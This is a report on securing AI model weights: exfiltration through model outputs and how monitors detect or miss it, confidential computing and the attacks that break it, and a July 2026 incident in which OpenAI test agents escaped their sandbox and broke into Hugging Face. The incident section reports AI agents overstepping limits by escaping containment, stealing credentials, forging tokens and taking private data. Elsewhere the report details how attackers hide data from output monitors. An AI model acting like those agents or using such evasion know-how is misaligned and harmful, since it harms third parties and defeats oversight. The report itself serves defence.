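Brown and colleagues say that compression shortens the theft from months to days, which fits the service that also sends images. Theft from a text-only service still takes half a year. They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so the thief's chance of finishing undetected is 0.999 raised to the number of days. For text alone, compression raises this chance from about 0.2% to 83%. They acknowledge that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much the thief sends, and this assumption probably understates the risk of detection for the fastest thefts.

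The quality of the stolen copy is harder to judge. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, by replacing groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical values. They then rebuilt the model and repaired it with further training on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 56.5%. The copy scored 54.9% at 1.15 bits per parameter and 48.4% at 0.58 bits. Copies made with AQLM, a leading compression method designed for running models efficiently, did no better than guessing at either size. Applying the same training to random weights also produced a model that scored no better than guessing, so the copy's ability came from the compressed weights.

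The 1.15-bit copy is compressed about fourteenfold, and its average prediction error on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which makes its predictions of each next token about 1.5 times as uncertain. Brown and colleagues somewhat generously describe this as sixteenfold compression with no loss in performance. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the exam at about 1.5 bits per parameter, although it had only a twentieth as much repair training. The theft times in the table assume half a bit per parameter, less than in any of these tests.

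Larger models may compress better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept its weights close to their original values even at 0.1 bits each, but nobody tested whether the rebuilt model still worked. The saving also depends on how the weights are already stored. A thief who finds a 4-bit file would shrink it only fourfold by compressing it to one bit per weight.

### Making stolen weights less useful

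Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. The first makes them harder to compress. Compression exploits similarities between weights, so the team trained a small model further with a penalty on such similarities. This made the model only 3–10% harder to compress.

The second defence regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief can convert the pieces into a common form. They recovered a working layer using few resources, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder. They conclude that the defence is insufficient on its own.

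Brown and colleagues preferred the third option, a forensic watermark. The owner makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights to encode a 128-bit record of when and where that copy was in use. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the owner can read the watermark to identify the server that leaked them, and use the result in court. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and they recovered it without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is an easy test, since the thief in their own scenario compresses the model and then trains it on 800 times as much text. They did not test deliberate removal either. The watermark doesn't prevent theft, so it mainly helps an owner who can find the stolen copy and has someone to sue.

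Their other suggestions concern the network. An inference server does one job, so its traffic is easier to check than an office computer's, although its load varies so much that some extra activity could go unnoticed. Brown and colleagues also suggest physically separating the language model from the machines that send images, voice and video to users. The server with the weights then sends only text, so its owner can set the limit on outgoing data for text alone.

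### Looking for unusual text

An egress limit counts bits regardless of their content. A simple filter can look for long strings of numbers or other obvious codes, but a thief can easily disguise these as words. Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposes a better check based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Random data written out as text has very high perplexity. Rinberg and colleagues consider both filters first defences that are easy to run, but point out that a capable attacker can hide data in word choices that all look natural. If "the cat sat" and "the cat lay" are both good sentences, a filter that checks only the text cannot detect that an attacker has swapped one for the other.

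### Recomputing the answers

The owner has the model, though, and can check what it would have written. Rinberg and colleagues model this as a security game. A referee draws a random string of bits, which stands in for the weights, and gives it to an attacker who controls the server. The attacker writes an answer, and a checker called the warden decides whether to flag it. If the warden lets the answer through, an accomplice outside must reconstruct the exact string from it. The warden counts as secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the attacker wins hardly more often than it would by guessing.

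The main theorem follows from counting. If the warden would accept only four versions of an answer, the attacker can convey two bits by choosing among them. If the string has ten bits (1,024 possibilities), the attacker therefore wins at most 4 times in 1,024. This holds for every hiding method, including those not yet invented, so the defender only has to keep the number of acceptable answers small.

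A language model gives every possible next token a score. The server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a computer always produces the same sequence. An honest server should therefore have only one possible answer for a given prompt, model and seed, and a verifier who knows all three should get the same answer.

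Repeated runs of a model differ slightly because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of the calculation. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since 100.4 rounds to 100 each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of one large model gave 80 different answers, even though the server always took the highest-scoring token. A single different token can change everything that follows. When Karvonen and colleagues compared token by token, over 98% of tokens matched.

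The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged answer through the model in one pass instead of generating a new answer. This gives the scores at every position as if all the earlier tokens had been correct. The verifier then recreates the random numbers and estimates how likely rounding is to explain each token. Suppose the totals are 2.30 for "sat" and 2.29 for "lay". If the server sent "lay", a rounding error of 0.01 could explain it. If it sent "refrigerator", with a total of −3, rounding could not.

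Rinberg and colleagues call a token safe if its estimated likelihood is above a threshold. A token below the threshold is suspicious if it ranks near the top of the model's original scores (roughly the top eight in their main result) and dangerous otherwise. They added the ranking because the likelihood estimate is imperfect. For the largest model, about 0.1% of honestly generated tokens got the worst possible score. A suspicious token can convey at most about three bits, because the attacker has only eight or so tokens to choose from.

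### The measured bound

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who avoids detection can use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry data, which slows extraction by a factor of more than 200. They calculate that extracting a 1 TB model from a service with about 1 TB of traffic per day would take over 200 days instead of about one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the check only slightly.

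The bound is cautious because it allows for an attacker who makes perfect use of every acceptable token. The comparison with no defence is less cautious. Brown and colleagues already assume that hidden data can make up only a tenth of the text, because answers have to look natural, and against such an attacker the improvement is closer to twentyfold. The 200-day estimate is also for uncompressed weights. Sixteenfold compression would cut it to about 12 days, so the owner still needs a tight egress limit.

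The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper's abstract gives less than 10⁻² (1%), while its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). If these are rates per token, a 1% rate would flag at least one token in 99% of honest 500-token answers, and a 0.01% rate would do so in about 5%.

### Cost and trust

Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because a GPU can process a finished text in parallel. Rinberg and colleagues put the difference at three to five times for short texts. The verifier also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Checking 1% of all answers would add about 0.2–0.3% to the computation. The operator would also need to keep logs and run a separate, well-protected verification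 server.

The check also flags ordinary bugs and any other departure from correct operation, which may make its expense easier to justify. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that worsened answers for weeks before anyone found it. Their version of the check needs no more than 300 tokens to reliably detect that a provider has secretly substituted a 4-bit copy of a model. It is less sensitive when the servers use different types of GPU, because correctly generated answers then vary more.

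The security guarantee holds only if the verification server runs its code correctly and does not itself leak the weights, the logs record what was actually sent out, and the attacker cannot predict which answers the verifier will check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using isolated hardware or several verifiers run by separate teams. They also assume that no data leaks through side channels.

The seed needs protection too. In the paper's main threat model, outside attackers can choose the seed, but an appendix assumes that they can't influence it. The stricter assumption seems necessary, since an attacker who can try many seeds may find one for which the honest answer already conveys the desired bits, so the owner should generate the seeds. If the accomplice doesn't know the seed, Rinberg and colleagues can prove tighter limits of roughly 0.02 bits per token under simplified assumptions.

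### When to raise the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues left open how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest policy, an alarm at the first dangerous token. It went off in 98–100% of honest runs of 250 answers. This would be expected even at the lower false-alarm rate, because each run contained 50,000 to 110,000 tokens. Worse, the policy never detected an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only high-ranking tokens, which can count as suspicious but never as dangerous.

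Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence across answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1. The score rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain, and otherwise falls or stays the same. They set the size of each change so that honest traffic does not raise the score on average. The chance that honest traffic ever brings the score to 200, which triggers the alarm, is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. With a further 0.5% for errors in measuring honest behaviour, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. The owner has to measure that behaviour while the server is known to be clean, and again after changing the software or hardware.

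The monitor caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who know the seed can limit themselves to near-ties, where honest servers also differ. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught such an attacker at 0.026 bits per token after about 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught no such attacker within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

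At 0.030 bits of hidden data per token, smuggling out a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter would take about 11 years, even using all the text OpenAI produces at its 2024 rate. Sixteenfold compression would cut that to eight months. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 30 answers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key, so inference servers should not hold keys to anything else. The simulated accomplices needed the model's internal scores to read the hidden data, so owners can also make reading it harder by not showing customers those scores. Anthropic's interface, for example, has no field for them.

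### Larger models and other ways out

Kimi K3 has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest model Rinberg and colleagues tested. Size alone may not matter much, but K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The two models of this type that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested produced three to four times as many mismatches on an honest server as the other two, which gives an attacker more room to hide data, though four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. Many commercial services also use a small model to draft answers faster (speculative decoding), and Rinberg and colleagues only discuss how to adapt their check to this. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored all three papers on recomputing answers, so they do not confirm each other independently.

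Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both study attackers who send model weights out in the model's responses. Checking responses would not catch someone who copies a checkpoint from a backup, because that theft produces no responses. An egress limit would still slow that person down if it covered the storage network as well as the inference servers, but it does nothing against someone who leaves with a drive.

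## Keeping weights encrypted while they are used

Whoever controls the operating system of an ordinary inference server can read the weights from its memory. Egress limits and output checks make it harder to get a copy out, but they don't prevent such reading. Confidential computing should prevent it by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer isolated even from the machine's lawful operator. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic adopts a definition that also requires the TEE to be "attested", meaning that an outsider can check what is running there before sending it anything secret.

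### From isolated memory to a released key

Cloud companies divide a server into virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer. The program that manages them, called the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. A processor that supports confidential computing encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the server's main operating system has. It decrypts data as they enter the chip and encrypts them again as they leave, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

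A developer can't tell from encryption alone what software is running inside a protected virtual machine. The operator could have loaded a program that saves the weights to a disk. The hardware therefore computes a measurement of the software at launch, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It signs the measurement with a private key to produce a statement called an attestation, and a chain of certificates links that key to the chip's manufacturer.

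NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a developer can use attestation to protect a model. The developer builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The machine's operator then configures the hardware and starts the protected virtual machine, which must prove that it is running the approved software on approved hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, the proof must include a fresh random number chosen by the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. If the checks pass, the key goes into the protected memory, where the program decrypts the weights. Otherwise, the system must withhold the key.

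The operator therefore runs a machine whose contents it is not allowed to see. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the operator responsible for the hardware, networking and monitoring, but denies it access to the unencrypted weights, the keys and the decrypted memory. The developer has no access to the customer's databases or logs.

### Graphics processors

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes NVIDIA's system, which encrypts the main processor's link to the GPU and the NVLink connections between GPUs. The GPU produces its own attestation, which the developer checks together with the main processor's. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after these checks succeed.

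Jain and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's hardware controls which programs may read the GPU's own memory but leaves that memory unencrypted for speed. "Encrypted in use" is therefore only partly accurate for a model on GPUs. The weights are encrypted on the links and in the main processor's memory, but they spend nearly all their time in GPU memory, where only access control protects them. Someone who could physically probe that memory could read the weights.

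A large model also needs many GPUs. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would fill at least 34 GPUs with 46 GB of memory each, the type Jain and colleagues used in their tests. Every machine that handles the weights has to support confidential computing, since a single unprotected one could expose them. NVIDIA's largest protected group of GPUs is one rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. If a model is spread over several racks, the developer has to protect the data travelling between them separately, because confidential computing does not encrypt those networks.

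Outsiders can check only part of NVIDIA's design, so developers who rely on it have to trust the company about much of the rest. When Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied it for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the only open-source component was the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. They pieced together the rest from scattered documents and experiments, and had to speculate about components they could not reach. They reported the weaknesses they found to NVIDIA.

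### How much slower protected models run

Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing adds about 10–20% to response time, citing one study of AI workloads on NVIDIA's H100 GPU and another of language models on protected processors and GPUs. They say this is why most inference still runs without it. The weights cross the encrypted link only once, when the server loads them, and traffic is small after that. When a model is spread over several GPUs, they constantly exchange intermediate results, so a result for one GPU may understate the slowdown.

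Small devices can also protect their models. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) ran existing models inside the protected mode of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for uses such as robots. They tested inference by classifying an image with MobileNetV2, a small vision model. They report 6% more inference time, and a 22% overhead compared with an application adapted to the protected mode by hand. MobileNetV2 is much smaller than a language model, and the protected code ran on the device's main processor, so these results are weak evidence of the overhead in a data centre.

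The developer can burn a secret into the chip's fuses before handing over the device, which then derives the decryption key from that secret. This lets the model start without an internet connection or an attestation, but the developer can no longer refuse the key if someone unauthorised obtains the device.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A hospital may want a model to answer questions about patient records without the records leaving its servers. The developer would then have to send the weights to the hospital, where a contract could forbid copying but not prevent it. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that confidential AI has so far protected the customer from the model, and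 that the standard does the reverse.

The manifest is a file that accompanies the encrypted weights. According to Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation), it identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software and the hardware evidence required. It is signed by both the developer and the custodian, who operates the key broker, the service that holds the key. The key broker must store the identity of the approved manifest in advance. Otherwise a thief could write a more permissive policy, sign it, and send it with a request for the key.

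To obtain the key, the hospital's server requests a single-use challenge from the broker. It then returns an attestation that combines the challenge with the measurement of its software and a temporary public key created for this launch. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU must also supply evidence.

The broker then checks that the certificates lead to a manufacturer it trusts, that the signatures are valid, and that no certificate or component has been revoked. It also checks for a correct response to the challenge, which shows that the evidence is fresh, and that the measurement is on the manifest's list. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key. Only the server that holds the matching private key can decrypt it, so someone who merely forwards another machine's attestation should not be able to read the model key.

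Permission also expires, so the server has to renew it at set intervals. If renewal fails, the server must stop serving the model and erase the key. This lets the developer end access later, but only if the serving software complies with these requirements. Siddique warns that the reference code's change of status doesn't prove that the key has been erased from memory.

An approved measurement doesn't make the software safe. If the serving program has a function that exports the weights, it will still pass attestation. Somebody has to review the code before adding its measurement to the approved list, and the program's outputs still need the kind of checks that Rinberg and colleagues propose.

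#### What OPAQUE tested

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. That is good evidence that the software builds consistently, but it doesn't show whether an attacker can get the key. OPAQUE lists only one GPU, so its tests don't show that the exchange works for a model spread over many GPUs.

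The public demonstration is much more limited. It runs the broker and the server in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder instead of a model key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the placeholder for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The reference software passes all 91 public tests, which cover the signatures, the release decision, custody while the model runs, and models derived from the original. But the tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks of the GPU. They can reveal a mistake in the broker's logic, but a developer still has to test the machines on which the weights will run.

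### Attacks on the memory modules

A server's main memory sits in modules that plug into slots outside the processor. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated confidential computing with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and works on DDR5, the type used in current servers.

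*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. The processor encrypts memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. For example, an observer who knows that the number 7 is encrypted as "QX" at one address can recognise it when "QX" appears there again, without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied the result with every write. Intel dropped this variation in the server version when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

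Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their attack equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key behind Intel's attestations from a fully updated machine that Intel's system still rated as trusted. They could then sign false attestations for any computer. They also presented another machine's GPU attestation as their own, and so passed NVIDIA's checks while running programs without protection. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

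*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, describes an attack that exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee. The processor can decrypt what it reads from memory, but it cannot tell whether the data is the latest version. The interposer drops some writes, so the processor keeps working with old data. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to take control of protected virtual machines and forge attestations. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The interposer costs less than $200, and an attacker who already controls the server's software needs only brief physical access to install it. It runs at the memory's normal speed, which makes it harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers, which had to slow the memory down.

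Some attacks need no physical access to the server, so locks and guards cannot prevent them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. *Mior* (2026), another software attack on SEV-SNP, lets a malicious hypervisor read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

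### Why a valid signature cannot reveal a stolen key

A small example of RSA, a common signature method, shows the problem. Suppose the public key is 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 2, the chip raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. To check it, the broker raises 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, the original message, so the signature is valid.

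A thief who knows the 7 would also get 29. The broker sees only the message, the signature and the public key, and all three are the same in both cases. Real attestation keys are far larger and may use other formulas, but a signature still proves only that the signer knew the private key, not where that key was at the time.

The broker's other checks don't close this gap. A thief can sign a fresh challenge with the stolen key, copy the approved measurement from the manifest, and insert their own temporary public key. The broker then encrypts the model key for the thief, who can decrypt the whole weight file on an unprotected computer. Revoking the stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft. Unless the broker accepts only particular chips, the thief doesn't need access to the customer's server either, because they could buy a server with an approved type of processor and take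 their time extracting its key.

A genuine attestation can still mislead a client about which server will be able to read its data. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues examined attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption of internet connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, all seven ways they tested of tying the attestation to the connection let an attacker have a legitimate server pass the check while the client encrypted its data for a malicious one. The manifest's temporary public key should prevent this, but these results are a good reason to have outsiders analyse this safeguard before relying on it.

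### The manufacturers' replies

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of what their products should withstand. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the attack does not change this position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop a year later. AMD has made at least one exception, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, where it provided updates as an extra precaution against a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope.

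Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption engine of current processors through microcode, the low-level software that it can update after sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel plans better attestation and trusted connections between protected virtual machines and accelerators such as GPUs, but it has given no dates. Neither change would by itself make memory encryption less predictable.

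The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud data centre. An attacker there would have to get past guards, open a particular server and control its software, and the cloud company has strong commercial reasons to prevent that. *TEE Anchor* also notes that guarded locations make these attacks harder.

It is much less reassuring for the Weight Custody Manifest, which is supposed to protect the weights from a customer who runs the model in its own building. That customer has physical access, administrator accounts and as much time as it likes. OPAQUE refers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The standard still makes copying the weights much harder for a curious administrator or an intruder from the internet. A determined customer might well succeed, though copying them would breach the contract and probably trade secret law. It might also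 violate section 1201, if the weights count as a copyrighted work.

Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or releasing secrets only to individual processors known to be in safe places. Some blockchain projects are already introducing such checks. To protect weights this way, the developer has to approve the building as well as the software, which brings back some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

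The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance but did not place it among the six most cost-effective priorities. The physical attacks help explain why they ranked tamper-proof hardware for weights as a separate priority.

### CloakLM: hiding the arrangement of the weights

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, needs no special hardware. Its trust assumptions are almost the reverse of confidential computing's. The developer rents a server and trusts its operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers, but not the hardware around it. An attack might come from another customer's machine on the same network, another customer's GPU on the same fabric, or a device attached to the wiring. In each case, the attacker can copy raw bytes but has no record of which bytes belong where.

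Common software stores the weights in long continuous stretches, with the layers in order, so the arrangement is easy to guess. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte blocks. It can scatter them again later to confuse someone who keeps watching. It also fills the idle capacity of the link to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

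Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (14 and 30 billion). They copied the GPU's memory and tried different orders of its pages until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could rebuild models of up to 11 gigabytes without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. Sixty-four megabytes make 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, far too many to try.

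A cleverer attacker would not try them all, however. Each page still contains about a million readable 16-bit weights. If the model is a customised version of a public one, as many companies' models are, the attacker could compare each page with the public file and probably find where it belongs. Jain and colleagues want rebuilding the model to cost more than training an equivalent one, but a failed eight-hour attempt with one method is little evidence that it would.

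CloakLM's test of eavesdropping on the link is weaker still. It used a software simulation of the eavesdropping device and a small classifier with two possible answers. CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt classifier from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The test was not repeated with a language model.

The overhead is low. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in ordinary operation, though the extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 36 seconds to that of the largest. Each scattering of Llama's pages takes about 1.6 seconds. Doing this once every 1,000 passes through the model adds an average of 1.6 milliseconds per pass, or about 5% if a pass takes 30 milliseconds. Scattering the pages only once, at startup, avoids this recurring delay and, according to Jain and colleagues, is enough against someone who copies the memory only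 once.

CloakLM does not protect against anyone who controls the server's software, because that person can look up where each page is. It therefore cannot replace the Weight Custody Manifest for a model on a customer's machines. It is more useful to a developer who rents GPUs without confidential computing. Jain and colleagues also recommend using it alongside confidential computing, which on its own leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory.

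## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's datasets

Confidential computing and egress limits suit files that nobody outside the company needs to read, but people who make datasets usually want others to use them. Many share them through Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models and over a million datasets. Companies also use Hugging Face for private work, and OpenAI's models copied some of that private data when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

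### Public, gated and private datasets

The owner of a dataset on Hugging Face can make it public, private or gated. Anyone can download a public dataset, while only the owner and chosen colleagues can see a private one. A gated dataset is listed publicly, but users must share their contact details and accept the owner's terms before they can download the files, as Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains. The owner can approve requests by hand or let the site approve them automatically, according to JFrog's *How to download private/gated models from Artifactory using HuggingFace Repositories*. A program that downloads gated files must present a token, a password-like string that identifies the user's account.

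Gating gives the owner a list of names and some basis for a complaint if a user breaks the terms. It doesn't control what happens to the file after download, and with automatic approval it does little more than record who downloaded it.

Hugging Face's servers enforce all three settings. Some of those servers have to read private files, so an intruder who takes one over can bypass the setting the owner chose.

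### Why an uploaded dataset can attack its host

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that its users upload (Kumari, *How AI guardrails fell short in Hugging Face's AI-driven breach*), which lets visitors look at the first rows or search a dataset without downloading it. Besides data, a dataset can include settings that specify where its files are and how to read them, and some formats let the author include short pieces of code. A stranger can therefore send instructions to Hugging Face's servers by uploading a dataset.

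The usual precaution is to isolate each processing job in a temporary environment that contains no passwords and has no connection to the internal network, and to delete that environment afterwards. A malicious dataset can then do little harm beyond its own job.

### From a test to a break-in

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are based on real vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their usual restrictions on hacking.

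OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. The models worked as agents, which use software tools and choose their own next steps, and they rarely gave up. They improvised a message board on a shared server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went looking for them.

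The test environment had no direct internet connection. The agents could install software only through an internal server that fetched packages from outside, and they found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software. By 9 July they had used the flaw to reach the open internet, where they collected Hugging Face credentials that users had carelessly published. One agent found 14 of these in a public Hugging Face dataset.

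On Saturday 11 July, the agents uploaded malicious datasets. The first made Hugging Face's servers disclose files containing credentials, and a later one made the servers run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from one processing job to administrator access on several clusters, which are groups of computers that run as one system.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement.

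OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer checking on its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to files that the agents had left with an outside service. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been replaced. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

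On 21 July, a week after Hugging Face stopped the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried it out and called them "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its own fuller account in a technical report in late August, which Underhill (2026) covered in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

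These accounts agree on the main events, but they come from the two companies involved, which also shared their findings with each other. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

It is unclear whether anyone broke the law. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the federal computer-misuse statute, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. But Robert Morris deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers. The statute's main offences require intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the models to enter Hugging Face.

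### What the agents took

According to Hugging Face, the agents accessed only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The only customer records they read concerned search queries. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary by the IT firm noze, adds that the agents read an internal database without changing it, and that network records rule out bulk copying. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models, datasets or apps, and its published software matched the expected versions.

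OpenAI's technical report describes a broader intrusion, in which the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They also altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the proposal was closed and the change never reached the published software. By contrast, noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what was left after the clean-up.

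The stolen test files were small, with one private archive at 16 megabytes and another at 731 megabytes. At an egress limit of 10 megabits per second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take 18.5 days, but transferring these two archives would take 13 seconds and just under ten minutes. A limit designed to protect model weights would therefore not have protected these files.

The agents also used public Hugging Face datasets to store stolen files and pass them to one another. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored post, describes how an outside security team retrieved 510 files from two of these repositories, including stolen files with their contents largely intact. Other visitors could have downloaded them too, so Hugging Face could not recall every copy. Such a leak is particularly harmful when the files contain test answers, because a model trained on them can score well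 without having the skill being tested.

### Which controls failed and which held

Isolation was the first safeguard to fail. The processing jobs ran in an environment that contained passwords and tokens, so the agents got their first production credentials just by making a job read its own settings. noze reports that a filter restricted the web addresses from which a dataset could load files, but did not cover files on the server itself. The jobs could also request temporary credentials from the cloud provider, but Hugging Face has since blocked these requests.

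OpenAI's test environment was better isolated, but the agents could still get out through the package server. Afterwards, OpenAI required every workload in that environment to run in its own small virtual machine, and at first it blocked all outgoing connections. Some tasks need packages or web pages, so OpenAI will probably have to allow some connections again, and each one needs its own limits.

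The credentials' broad access did more damage. A setup error had given one shared system account full administrator rights over several clusters, and the agents stole its credential. They also found the key Hugging Face uses to sign identity tokens. Anyone with that key can create a valid token for any user. One agent used a forged token to download the 731-megabyte file from a user's private account.

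Another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had less success. It took over a processing server and obtained the server's temporary credentials, which were narrower because Hugging Face had applied the principle of least privilege. The agent could read information about the server itself, but the cluster denied its requests for stored secrets and wider listings.

noze concludes that the real failure was in identities rather than in code. That seems mostly right. Nobody can find every flaw in software that has to read strangers' files, whereas a list of accounts with full administrator rights should be short enough to check regularly. Still, the agents could not have stolen these credentials without the flaws in the code.

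Admission rules determine which programs may start on a cluster and with what permissions. According to noze, the agents started a program with access to a server's entire disk, which gave them full control of that server, and then spread to eleven servers. Processing a dataset shouldn't require such access, so an admission rule could have blocked the program. The agents did this nearly three hours before they obtained the shared administrator credential, so a strict rule might have stopped them in time. Once they had the credential, a rule would have helped less, because an administrator can usually change the rules. Hugging Face has tightened its admission rules.

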